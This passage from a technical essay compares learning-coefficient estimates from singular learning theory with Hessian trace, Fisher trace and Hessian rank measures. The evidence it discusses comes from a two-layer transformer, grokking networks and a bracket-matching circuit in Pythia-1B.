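The exact coefficient is the same for the first two losses, but the estimates differ fourfold because the curvatures differ. When the curvature is far below γ/nβ, here about 6.7, the estimate is nearly proportional to the curvature. If all of a head's directions were that shallow, the head's estimate would be a rescaled Hessian trace. Directions much steeper than 6.7 contribute about a half each, so together they add about half their number to the estimate. A quartic direction contributes noticeably only if it is steep enough to raise the loss before the penalty stops the draw, as in the last row.

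Ji and colleagues point out that near a trained network any such estimate is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections. They also prove that the exact coefficient is half the rank of the Fisher matrix wherever the predictions respond to the same number of independent weight directions at every nearby point. The exact coefficient can therefore differ from a count of curved directions only where the number of independent directions changes. This happens with u⁴, where the predictions respond to u everywhere except at zero.

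This is a strong argument, but it does not establish how large the corrections are in a real transformer, which Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B. Also, even if an estimate depended entirely on the curvatures of a head's many directions, it could still differ from their sum, the trace, because it counts steep directions instead of adding up the curvatures. A researcher might then need the whole spectrum of curvatures to replace the estimate, which takes more work to compute than the trace.

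### Limits that no checkpoint reaches

The exact coefficient describes what happens as the tolerance ε goes to zero. The theory's main results also assume that the number of samples grows without bound while the network stays the same size. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that real networks are not close enough to this limit for the results to apply. Its author does not oppose the measurements, and worked with Nina Panickssery on estimating learning coefficients for networks that do modular addition.

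One reason is that the error in the theory's approximation at a finite sample size can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with something like the parameter count. The author concedes that such worst cases often don't occur in practice.

The other reason is that small changes to the loss can remove an exact singularity. Suppose the loss is u⁴ + 0.001u² instead of u⁴. For tolerances well above one in a million, the quartic term dominates and the low-loss region shrinks at the rate for λ = 1/4. For much smaller tolerances the quadratic term dominates, so the exact coefficient is 1/2, as at any ordinary minimum. The data, the architecture and numerical rounding can all add small terms like this to the loss of a real network. The essay's author therefore expects a realistic network's exact coefficient to be close to that of an ordinary quadratic minimum, apart from small corrections for symmetries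 of the architecture. A much lower estimate reflects the loss at some finite scale, and the zero-tolerance limit does not explain it.

The essay considers the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller matrices. The theory makes a distinctive prediction when some of the target matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular values instead tend to fall smoothly, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth singular value is still 6% of the first, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. The essay claims that the theory then fails to predict even how fast the free energy grows with the amount of data. It leaves out most of the calculation, so this result deserves less weight than the argument about fragility.

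The essay's author still admires much of the empirical work, including that on susceptibilities and attention heads. In this view, the estimate is a thermodynamic quantity, a kind of heat capacity, and can be informative whether or not the loss has singularities. This seems the right way to limit the objection, because the estimate can track development well without equalling the exponent in Watanabe's theorems.

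But the objection does remove one reason to expect the coefficient to outperform the Fisher trace. The description-length theorem and the independence from units hold for the exact exponent. If the estimate measures something else at a finite scale, they need not hold for it, and researchers have to show by experiment that it is useful, as they would for a signal with no theory behind it. The gap between the theory and the estimate is widest in the middle of training, when the checkpoint is usually not at a minimum of the training loss.

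### Generalisation and development

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues instead that the theory does not explain why trained networks generalise, meaning do well on data they have not seen. Networks can fit their training data in many ways that would generalise badly, yet training usually finds one that generalises well. Some proponents had suggested that low learning coefficients correspond to simple functions, which tend to generalise.

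Skalse's counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to degree four. It multiplies several parameters to produce each higher-degree coefficient, so the parameters can change in many ways without changing the polynomial. Skalse argues that this gives the lowest learning coefficient to a more complicated polynomial than the one a person would consider the natural fit. Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function therefore depends on how the model turns parameters into functions, which the general theory hardly covers.

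Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of Wang's co-authors, largely accepted this in the discussion below the post. He replied that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine nearly correct parameters within a particular model, which differs from the simplicity of the function itself. He also agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well.

Part of this objection also applies to measuring development. The theory alone does not show that a head with a higher coefficient performs a more complicated computation in any everyday sense. Wang and colleagues' phrase counts are useful because they give independent evidence of such a link in one network. Comparing a head with itself at successive checkpoints avoids differences in architecture, but the same function can still have different coefficients at different weights.

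Skalse's other objections matter less here. He argues that results about infinite data are uninteresting because classical theory already explains generalisation in that case, and he doubts that highly singular points dominate learning when data are finite or the loss is not perfectly smooth. Those claims are about where training ends up, and a researcher can measure how tightly the weights are constrained at a checkpoint without knowing what led training there.

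The two sides hold similar views on development. Skalse expects that the theory may help with abrupt changes during training, including grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only starts to generalise much later. Murfet said he saw the theory as currently more useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure than for the generalisation puzzle.

Some later work supports that expectation. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for the learning coefficients of quadratic networks and finds that the coefficient's trajectory tracks the emergence of generalisation. Exact formulas also avoid the doubts about sampling. However, grokking is plainly visible in held-out loss, so the result does not settle whether the coefficient reveals anything a simpler signal would miss.

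### Equal power with less machinery

If two signals answer a question equally well, there is a good case for using the simpler one. Researchers estimate learning coefficients with a sampler, and each of its settings can be wrong or can be adjusted until the curve looks right. An ablation also has settings, such as the replacement value, but their effects are easier to see.

The essay *My impression of singular learning theory* makes a similar argument about the theory itself. Its author treats the parameters as a finite set of settings, as they are in a computer, and counts a function as simpler when more of those settings produce it. Training is more likely to find these simpler functions. The author asks what singular learning theory adds to this account, and says that knowing the theory's limiting results has not led to any new predictions about neural networks.

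One commenter responded with the example of a two-parameter model that computes θ₁θ₂x, with loss θ₁²θ₂². The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, and all these settings give the same function. Singular learning theory still singles out the origin, where the two lines of zero-loss settings cross. The essayist replied that counting near-zero-loss settings on a grid also favours the region around the origin, and asked why it matters which of the settings training reaches if the function is the same.

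The difference between weights and functions can matter when the aim is to describe components. If θ₁ and θ₂ belong to different components, the example is equivalent to the loss (au)². When θ₁ is 0, its coefficient is 0 if θ₂ is 0 and 1/2 if θ₂ is 1. A count of functions would not show this difference, but the second derivative with respect to θ₁ does, because it is 0 at the first point and 2 at the second. The example is therefore a reason to examine weights as well as functions, but not to prefer the coefficient to the Hessian.

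Proponents can also point out that the theory led them to new measurements, including data-refined coefficients and susceptibilities. This is a real benefit, and a sceptic who asks only whether two curves look alike will miss it. But even when the theory suggests a comparison, such as the one between code and general text, a simpler signal may turn out to be the better way to make it.

### A signal that moves for many reasons

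Even an exact coefficient would not be enough to identify a circuit, because many kinds of change can alter how tightly the data constrain the weights. Ji and colleagues accept that a change in geometry cannot by itself show which computation changed.

The direction of the change is not much help either, because the coefficient can rise or fall as structure forms. Nasufi (2024) reports in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* that the coefficient falls as a small transformer learns more structured solutions, for example when its heads specialise. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the coefficient rises in some stages and falls in others, and most stages coincide with new internal structure or a change in behaviour.

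In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher used a toy model of superposition to test how specific the coefficient is. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The network receives a list of feature values, many of them zero, compresses it into two numbers, and uses the same weights to approximate the original list. Each feature the network keeps corresponds to a direction in a plane.

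The event to detect was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00. An effective rank of 1.81, under the entropy formula, means the larger of the two singular values is about 72% of their sum. At 2.00 they are equal, so the network uses both dimensions evenly.

The researcher trained the network from 20 random seeds with identical settings. Only about a quarter of the runs showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, and about one in five got stuck in a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the coefficient was consistently higher at the jump's midpoint than at random points in the same run. This is modest evidence in the coefficient's favour, since it rests on about five runs.

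Two other results were less favourable. First, the researcher varied the sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features, one for each dimension, so there is no superposition and no jump. Yet the coefficient drifted about three times as far during training as it did at 0.7, the setting used for the 20 seeds. Second, recognisable features emerged around step 700, well before the jump in rank, but the measurable change in the coefficient came with the later jump. The researcher concluded that drift in the coefficient is not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

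That conclusion is reasonable for total drift, but the comparison between sparsities has a flaw. Features are present 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% at 0.7. A badly reconstructed feature therefore adds to the loss more than twice as often at 0.3, which makes the loss steeper. As the one-weight examples showed, a steeper loss can raise the estimate even when the exact coefficient stays the same. This could account for some of the threefold difference.

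Total drift also differs from the measure used in the main developmental study. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* places stage boundaries at critical points of the coefficient's curve, where it levels off or changes direction. A curve can drift far without a critical point, or have several while drifting little. A fairer test would check whether critical points appear at a sparsity of 0.3, and how often they coincide with the jump at 0.7.

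The experiment also gives little evidence on whether the coefficient is better or worse than effective rank, because effective rank defined the event and so was bound to detect it perfectly. A fair comparison would need an event defined in some other way, and this toy model offers one. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* shows that the network has critical points at which the features form a regular polygon, and presents theory indicating that the learning coefficients of these polygons determine transitions in the Bayesian posterior. Every regular polygon with three or more corners has two equal singular values, and hence an effective rank of exactly 2, so effective rank would miss a change from five corners to six. The coefficient might detect that change, but so would counting the features with non-zero weights.

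Finally, the experiment measured the coefficient of a whole, very small network, so it did not test Wang and colleagues' claim that coefficients for separate heads reveal specialisation. Measuring one component at a time might exclude some of the unrelated change, but not all of it, because a head's coefficient also responds to changes elsewhere in the network.

Proponents' more basic reply is that a measure of complexity should change whenever complexity does, whether or not a circuit forms. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), for instance, describes the local learning coefficient as a formal measure of the complexity of a parameter setting. A network at a sparsity of 0.3 still has to learn its two features, so its coefficient should change.

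This reply is correct, but it concedes the most important practical point. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, another essay by proponents, presents estimating the coefficient as a first step toward tools that detect sudden changes during training. If ordinary learning also moves the coefficient, such a tool will need another signal to distinguish the changes of interest.

### Confirmation alongside other signals

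The researcher who ran the toy experiment still recommended using the coefficient, but with several seeds and as confirmation alongside signals such as effective rank or the sizes of the features' weight vectors. Bau Lab, which studies the internals of neural networks, teaches a similar general standard in its course on the subject. Students look for related metrics that change sharply at the same time, and for a transition that recurs at a similar point across random seeds.

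Barez and colleagues describe the existing evidence as largely retrospective, because researchers find a change in the coefficient after training and match it to an event they already know about. The multigram circuit is a partial exception because falling coefficients prompted the search for it, but that search also took place after training. Nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition before it happens.

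Requiring several signals to change sharply together can be too strict for components. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in the network. If a head's coefficient rises smoothly during such a transition, it may correctly reflect how that head developed.

A second signal adds little confirmation if it often moves when nothing of interest is happening. Suppose the coefficient moves in 90% of the periods in which a circuit forms and in 60% of other periods. Effective rank has suggested that a circuit is forming, and the researcher puts the probability at 50%. If the two measures have independent errors, the probability rises only to 60% when the coefficient also moves, and falls to 20% when it stays flat.

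On these numbers, the coefficient is better for ruling out a period than for confirming that a circuit formed in it. Ruling periods out requires a signal that responds to almost everything, and the toy experiment gives some reason to doubt that the coefficient does. Its measurable change came with the later jump in rank, so a researcher who skipped the periods when it barely changed might have missed the emergence of features near step 700.

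## Comparison with Hessian and Fisher measures in a two-layer transformer

If the learning coefficient responds to something that curvature misses, the two should sometimes diverge, and the divergence should correspond to a real event in the network. To look for such divergences in their two-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues compared the coefficient's curves over training with those of the Hessian trace, the Fisher trace and the approximate rank of the Hessian. The comparison is substantively the same in their 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

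They put much more effort into the Hessian trace than into the other two measures:

| Measure | Measured for | Data samples | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Whole network and single heads, on the Pile and on code | 100 | 50 |
| Fisher trace | Whole network | 30 | 5 |
| Hessian rank | Whole network | 3 | 1 |

### The whole network

The trace of the whole network shows the boundary between the first and second stages of training, and the one between the third and fourth, when induction heads start to form. It does not show the boundary between the second and third stages. After the fourth stage, the learning coefficient mostly stops rising, while the trace keeps going up.

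The missed boundary is weaker evidence than it looks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* placed the boundaries at critical points of the whole-network coefficient, so the coefficient matches all of them by construction and no other signal can do better. Changes in behaviour and internal structure give the stages some independent support, but even the coefficient doesn't show this boundary in every training run.

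The disagreement after the fourth stage could come from curvature alone. A direction's curvature can add to the trace without limit, but a quadratic direction can add at most 1/2 to an estimated coefficient. If a direction's second derivative grows from 100 to 1,000 during training, the trace rises by 900. With the settings used for the heads (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), the direction's contribution to the estimate rises only from 0.47 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues found that the largest curvature during training was about 5,000, so the network has directions with curvature this high. If their curvature kept growing late in training, the trace would rise and the coefficient would barely move, even if the loss were exactly quadratic.

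### Single heads

In layer 0, the traces partly separate the types of head. They also line up with the composition scores, which measure how well a later head can use what an earlier head writes:

- The traces of the previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, stay on a plateau until these heads' composition scores with the induction heads reach their maximum.
- The multigram heads all peak around the end of the second or third stage, close to a turning point in their own composition scores.
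- The current-token head, 0:5, stands apart because of the size of its trace, and its plateau ends at about the time its composition scores spike.

The head-level traces may therefore show some of the change between the second and third stages that the whole-network trace misses. The matches are loose, though, because the researchers looked at the curves before choosing whether to match a peak or the end of a plateau for each head. With several noisy curves and two kinds of event to choose from, some matches could be luck.

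Layer 1 is less clear. Most of its multigram heads have similarly shaped traces, but induction head 1:6 could plausibly belong with them. The other induction head, 1:7, stands out because its trace peaks later. Clustering the learning coefficients worked better, isolating both induction heads. This is probably the best evidence for the coefficient in this comparison, because the induction heads were labeled from their attention patterns, not from the coefficient.

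The comparison would be stronger if both signals had gone through the same test. Wang and colleagues ran clustering algorithms on the coefficients but judged the traces by eye. They also plotted the traces on a logarithmic scale and the coefficients on a linear one, which changes how similar two curves look. They could easily have run K-means on the traces as well, on both scales.

The head traces are also noisier than the coefficient curves, which have clear critical points. The traces of 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 have noisy plateaus. The trace of 1:6 has two peaks, and Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether the second is a separate event, the end of a plateau that began with the first, or an artefact. More random vectors would probably remove some of the noise, but the trace already took about as much compute as the coefficient. The coefficient therefore has the practical advantage of giving clearer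 curves for similar compute, whether or not it measures anything new.

It is also hard to say how often the learning coefficient and the Hessian trace agree. Wang and colleagues write that rises and falls in the coefficient correlate with changes in the trace during the first, second and fifth stages, and less reliably during the third and fourth. This seems inconsistent with the whole-network curves, which diverge after the fourth stage. The statement may be about single heads, but they give no correlation for any stage, so readers can't check. Knowing which signal is right would be most useful in the third and fourth stages, because that is when the previous-token and induction heads develop.

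### Traces on code

The coefficient's most impressive result on single heads was separating the two induction heads when the data was switched to code. The Hessian trace fails to separate them. On code it is much noisier than on the Pile, doesn't reflect most stage boundaries, and seems to add nothing to the ordinary head traces.

Wang and colleagues call this result inconclusive because some earlier runs with less compute gave less noisy curves. If the noise came only from using too few samples, more compute should have reduced it, so something else in the method may be causing it.

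One likely difficulty is that a Hessian trace can be negative, as some of the head traces on code are. Cullen and colleagues give the example of x² − y², which curves steeply in both directions but has a trace of 0 because the two curvatures cancel. Curvatures can't cancel this way at a minimum of the loss, but the network may not be at one on code. A small trace there could mean either that a head hardly matters or that large curvatures of opposite sign cancel. The coefficient's estimates also assume a minimum, but its curves stayed readable.

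The Fisher trace avoids the cancellation because it is never negative. Wang and colleagues did not compute a Fisher trace for each head on code, which would have been a fairer comparison for the data-refined coefficient.

### The Fisher trace

They estimated the Fisher trace for the whole network on new passages that the network generated at each checkpoint. It has largely the same shape as the Hessian trace, but they dropped it because it is noisier.

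They attribute the extra noise to the changing text, and suggest keeping the same passages and reweighting them as the network's probabilities change. The small sample probably contributed too. Thirty passages and 5 random vectors give 150 combinations, compared with 5,000 for the Hessian trace. So this experiment does little to show how good a Fisher trace can be, and it leaves out single heads, where the claims about the coefficient are most interesting. Ji and colleagues' version, which covers every component, is a much stronger competitor.

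### The rank of the Hessian

In theory, the rank is the most relevant of the three measures, because like the coefficient it counts directions and ignores how steep they are. To prove that half the rank is a lower bound on the coefficient, Wang and colleagues use a result called the Thom splitting lemma. If the Hessian at a minimum has rank r, a change of variables splits the excess loss into two parts that share no variables:

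excess loss = (a quadratic function of r variables) + (some function of the remaining variables).

The learning coefficient λ is the sum of the learning coefficients of the two parts. The quadratic part contributes r/2 and the other part contributes at least 0, so λ ≥ r/2.

For the loss u² + v⁴, the rank r is 1 and the bound r/2 is 1/2, while λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The extra 1/4 comes from v, the direction with no curvature. An exact coefficient and an exact rank would answer the main question directly, because λ − r/2 is the part of the coefficient that second-order curvature does not capture. But the penalty γ can push an estimated coefficient below half the rank, as it did for the loss u², where the estimate was 0.12 and half the rank was 0.5.

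The rank is also hard to estimate. The network has about 3 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 3 million eigenvalues, and almost none of them will be exactly zero. The researchers therefore count the eigenvalues above a threshold τ.

1. Take a step function that is 0 below τ and 1 above it. Its sum over all the eigenvalues is the count.
2. Approximate the step by a polynomial p, here of degree 100.
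3. Use Hutchinson's estimator on the matrix p(H), whose trace is the sum of p over the eigenvalues. Each random vector now takes about a hundred Hessian-vector products where the ordinary trace needs one.

The polynomial has to be accurate over a range that contains every eigenvalue, because it diverges outside that range. A wider range makes the step more gradual. The eigenvalues also change greatly during training, so Wang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the range and the threshold.

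The fixed method used a range of −1,000 to 6,000 and a τ of 500 throughout training. It counts the same thing at every checkpoint, but its resolution is poor early on, when the eigenvalues are small. The adaptive method used the largest absolute eigenvalue at each checkpoint, setting the range to 1.2 times that value on either side of zero and τ to 7% of it. Its resolution is better, but the meaning of the count changes between checkpoints, and noise in the largest eigenvalue affects the count.

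Neither method worked well. The fixed count stayed between about 8,310 and 8,350 throughout training. It barely changed early on and later looked somewhat like the Hessian trace. The adaptive count stayed between about 21,700 and 22,050 and showed no pattern the researchers could interpret. They call the result inconclusive because the counts miss known stage boundaries and depend heavily on the method. They can't tell whether the rank itself or their estimate of it caused these problems.

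A rough check suggests that the estimate is at fault. If 8,300 directions really had curvatures above 500, they would add more than 4 million to the Hessian trace, but the measured trace is only on the order of 100,000. Negative curvatures would have to cancel nearly all of the difference. More likely, the polynomial is slightly above 0 where it should be exactly 0. With 3 million eigenvalues, most of them probably close to zero, an error of 0.3% at zero would produce a count of about 8,300. In that case, only the variation of about 40 in the count reflects real steep directions, and the curve shows little about how an accurate rank would change.

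Wang and colleagues propose several improvements, including measuring the rank in a model small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly but large enough to develop in stages. They also propose choosing τ based on the loss the network would have if all directions below the threshold were dropped, which would tie the cutoff to the loss instead of leaving it arbitrary.

### Clearer curves or new information

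In the summary that opens their appendices, Wang and colleagues write that the coefficient "consistently outperforms these other techniques". They are more careful when discussing the results, where they call the differences from the Hessian trace "tentative evidence" that the coefficient doesn't merely repeat the trace, and say that the coefficient appears to give a clearer picture of this one model.

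The careful version of the claim is the right one, because "consistently" needs more than one usable comparison with a mixed result. The coefficient's developers compared the curves by eye, without a score that applied to every signal. They had tuned the coefficient's sampler carefully, and by their own account two of the four comparisons (the rank and the trace on code) were inconclusive. This doesn't mean they judged unfairly, and they are open about the weaknesses.

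They also argue that any agreement between the signals is non-trivial, because the sampler and the trace estimator work so differently that the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

This is a good argument that the sampler works, but a weaker one that two separate properties of the network mark the same events, because both methods measure how much the loss rises when the weights move a little. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives a short proof of the connection. It adds Gaussian noise to each weight in proportion to the weight's size and shows that, as σ goes to 0, the average rise in loss divided by the noise variance σ² approaches half the trace of a Hessian rescaled in the same way. Some agreement between a sampled coefficient and a trace is therefore expected whenever the draws stay close to the checkpoint.

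The magnitudes are consistent with this. If all of a head's directions were shallow, its estimated coefficient under Wang and colleagues' settings would be its Hessian trace multiplied by nβ/(2γ), or 0.075. The head traces on the Pile are roughly 100 to 1,000, which would give coefficients of about 8 to 75. The reported coefficients run up to roughly 80. This is only a comparison of magnitudes, and steep directions would lower the prediction, perhaps by a lot. Still, the size of the estimates does not require a contribution from beyond second order.

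### The same comparison during grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the Hessian trace alongside the whole-network coefficient in a very different network, one that groks, meaning that it generalises long after it has fitted its training data. It learns addition modulo 53, which means giving the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 53. It has two layers and 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input. Cullen and colleagues averaged the curves over 100 random seeds and used 100 random vectors for each trace, so noise is much less of a concern than in the transformer.

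The trace and the learning coefficient both peak before the networks generalise, then fall. Up to this point, the trace is as good a signal of the transition as the coefficient. Once accuracy on the training and held-out data has levelled off, the trace starts to rise, while the coefficient keeps falling until it reaches a plateau.

This resembles the late part of the transformer's training, where the trace also rose without a matching rise in the coefficient. Cullen and colleagues think further training, influenced by weight decay (a penalty on large weights), reduces the number of directions that matter, which lowers the coefficient. They think the remaining directions become steeper at the same time, which raises the trace. They conclude that curvature alone is not a complete measure of complexity.

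Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the *sum* of the curvatures is an incomplete measure. By their formula, the exact coefficient at a typical solution of this network is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights changes the network's function. Each hidden unit contributes 158 of these directions. With their squared-error loss, the total number of directions is also the rank of the Hessian at an exact solution. If their interpretation is right and the network stays near such solutions, an accurate count of the curved directions would fall with the coefficient, and second-order curvature would be enough to track it.

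The formula can fail at special solutions. For example, if weight decay shrinks all of a hidden unit's weights to zero, the unit's effect on the output grows only as the cube of a small change to those weights. The loss then has no curvature in the directions of those weights, but these directions can still add to the coefficient. Plotting a reliable estimate of the rank beside the coefficient after the networks generalise would show whether such directions make a measurable difference.

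## Separating curvature from everything else in Pythia-1B

A sampled coefficient and a separately estimated trace can disagree because they use different samples, carry different noise, or cover different distances from the checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues avoided most of these problems by computing the estimate twice from the same random displacements of a component's weights, once with the model's real loss and once with a quadratic approximation to it. Any gap between the two values must come from the shape of the loss beyond its curvature.

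Such a gap would not by itself show that the coefficient reveals how the model works. They therefore chose a task with a known algorithm and used only interventions to identify the components that carry it out.

### The bracket circuit

The task is to complete strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] )". Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. A simple algorithm tracks the open brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one when a bracket closes, so the correct closing bracket always matches the top of the stack. Because we know the algorithm, we can compute the exact value of every intermediate quantity at every position, such as the nesting depth or the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket.

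The main measurements use 128 strings with four bracket types, which contain 5,475 positions where the next token is a closing bracket. At the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction is the correct closing bracket at only 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

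To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each of the 144 components, then restored components to an ablated model one at a time until it had recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closer. Attention patterns, path patching and other standard tools then gave them roles for 26 components:

| Step | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
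| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the required bracket type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closer | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

They checked the second step by finding 24 directions in the model's activations that encode the stack and removing them from the outputs of the components that update it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

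The circuit is well supported but incomplete. Keeping only the part of each component's output that encodes the named quantities preserved 76% of the model's preference for the correct closer. The roles also describe the finished model, and the heads that helped changed during training. On strings with two bracket types, one layer-7 head helped at step 1,000, a second was more important at step 3,000, and a third was the only one of the three still helping at the end. This limits the comparisons below less than it might, because most of them use ablation effects at each checkpoint rather than the role labels.

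### One set of draws, two losses

For each component, Ji and colleagues drew random directions z in the space of its weights and moved the weights by a small multiple r in each direction, then by the same amount the opposite way. Averaging over the two signs cancels every odd power of r. The average divergence from the original predictions is then

average K = A·r² + B·r⁴ + smaller terms.

A is half the Fisher trace. B, the quartic coefficient, is positive if the loss rises faster than a parabola and negative if it levels off.

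For a component with one weight u and loss u²/2 + cu⁴, A is 1/2 and B is 3c, because the average of z⁴ for a standard normal variable is 3. The second derivative at zero is 1 for every c, so c can be detected from the quartic coefficient B but not from any measurement of curvature at the checkpoint.

Repeating every draw at half the distance isolates the quartic coefficient B, because K(r) − 4K(r/2) cancels the quadratic term exactly for each direction and leaves ¾Br⁴. B would be hard to find by subtracting an estimate of the quadratic term, Ar², from the average loss, since a small error in A could produce an error larger than Br⁴.

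The learning coefficient estimate works in the same way. Let q_K be the estimate from the real divergence and q_Q the one from its quadratic approximation. If a few draws happen to fall in unusually steep directions, both estimates go up together, so the luck of the draw mostly cancels when we subtract one from the other. For small r, the difference is

q_K − q_Q ≈ τ·r⁴·B,

where τ is the inverse temperature, called nβ in the earlier formulas.

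They also accepted only draws that barely changed the model's predictions. The divergence could be at most 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), accuracy could change by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix could move by more than half its typical weight size. Standard SGLD chains move weights much further than this in Pythia-1B.

Theory gave good reason to expect component-level learning coefficients to capture something beyond curvature. Suppose the loss is (y + x²)², with x and y in different components. The full network has a coefficient of 1/2, as expected from its one constrained direction. But if we freeze y at 0, the loss for x is x⁴, which has no curvature at zero and a coefficient of 1/4. Freezing the rest of the network can therefore create a direction that affects the loss but that the Hessian misses.

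### From a trace to a count

The formula for a single weight with a quadratic loss extends easily to a whole component. Here μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the curvatures along the component's directions, and r is the width of the Gaussian penalty that keeps the draws near the checkpoint, so 1/r² is the γ of earlier formulas.

The draws in direction i have variance r²/(1 + τr²μᵢ), and the average loss from that direction is half its curvature times this variance. Multiplying by τ and adding up the directions gives

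q = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

Ji and colleagues note that this is half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in his 1992 work on Bayesian neural networks. The derivation does not require singular learning theory.

As with one weight, shallow directions contribute in proportion to their curvature and steep ones contribute about 1/2 each, with the change occurring around τr²μ = 1. When τr² is small enough that every direction is shallow, the estimate is half the trace times τr². When τr² is large, the estimate becomes the constrained-direction count.

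Suppose τr² is 1 and a component has three directions, with curvatures of 1,000, 1 and 0.001. They contribute 0.4995, 0.25 and 0.0005.

| Curvatures | Count | Half the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1 and 0.001 | 0.75 | 500.5 |
| 2,000, 1 and 0.001 | 0.75 | 1,000.5 |
| 1,000, 9 and 0.001 | 0.95 | 504.5 |

Doubling the largest curvature doubles the trace but barely changes the count. Raising the middle curvature from 1 to 9 increases the count by more than a quarter and the trace by less than 1%. The two summaries can therefore reflect quite different changes, even though both are computed from the same three curvatures.

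The count also depends on the threshold. If τr² increases to 1,000, the third direction comes into range and the count for the first row becomes 1.25.

In Pythia-1B, a head has 2.1 million weights and an MLP block 33.6 million, too many to list all the curvatures. Ji and colleagues used stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the sum of a function over all the curvatures from a modest number of Hessian-vector products. They ran 32 steps from each of four random vectors, for every component at every checkpoint. The attempt to estimate Hessian rank in the two-layer transformer probably failed because it required approximating a sudden step at the threshold. Here each direction's contribution rises gradually, which is easier to approximate. The count at τr² = 10⁶ typically varied by only 1.4% between random vectors.

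At the final checkpoint, the estimate was proportional to the trace until τr² reached about 10. It then grew more slowly than the trace, falling to 58% of the proportional value at τr² = 10³, 28% at 10⁴ and 4% at 10⁶. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶, the count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr², and beyond 10⁶ it grew faster. A rough calculation from the reported medians gives a typical head a count of about 2,000 at τr² = 10⁶ and about 14,000 at 10⁷.

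The count of constrained directions does not plateau as the threshold changes, so there is no definite number of them, and a component's count is meaningful only together with its threshold. This agrees with the argument in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks lack the clean singularities that the theory's exact results assume.

The regime a published estimate comes from also matters. Ji and colleagues sampled a learning coefficient for all 144 components at the final checkpoint, using a Metropolis sampler that passed its convergence checks, with τr² set to 10. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ablation results, but 0.997 with the Fisher trace. At this setting the learning coefficient and the trace are practically the same measurement, so the agreement with ablation is as much a result about the trace as about the learning coefficient.

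### Shared trends and individual components

To test whether a signal follows a component's development, which a ranking at one checkpoint does not show, Ji and colleagues used partial correlations of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, with the controls described earlier. They set aside six checkpoints for choosing settings and used the other 148.

The mismatched pairings used the median ablation curve of all components and the curve of a different component chosen at random. The table gives median correlations over components. The analyses of the count and the gain Fisher also controlled for the Fisher trace.

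| Signal | Own ablation effect | Median ablation curve | Random other component | Own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

A component's trace has a correlation of 0.51 with that component's importance, barely higher than its correlation of 0.50 with the typical component's importance. Across the model, traces fall by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rise again late, and two components' traces typically have a rank correlation of 0.91.

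The trace may still contain something specific to the component. A median over 144 curves is much smoother than any single curve, so it is easier to correlate with. Another component's curve is probably a fairer control because it is about as noisy as the component's own, and it gives a correlation of only 0.26. For 82% of components, the correct pairing also gave a higher correlation than the typical mismatched one. But it would be hard to tell from a rise in one head's trace whether the head or the whole model had changed.

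An experiment with hybrid models explains why. For 33 components, it used pairs of checkpoints about 6,000 steps apart. The model's weights were divided into three groups: the component's own, those upstream that supply its input, and the rest, which are mostly downstream. Taking each group from either the earlier or the later checkpoint gives eight models, and the trace was measured in all of them. Each group's share of the total change in the trace is the change from swapping that group, averaged over every order in which the three groups could be swapped.

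The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in the trace, downstream weights for 44%, and upstream weights for 35%. The component's own weights pushed the trace in the direction it moved only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the late rise, upstream changes explained the whole increase, and the components' own weights would have lowered the trace. The exact shares are uncertain because a hybrid of two checkpoints is a mismatched network. Still, the result fits the earlier example of the loss (au)², where u's curvature jumps because a different component changed.

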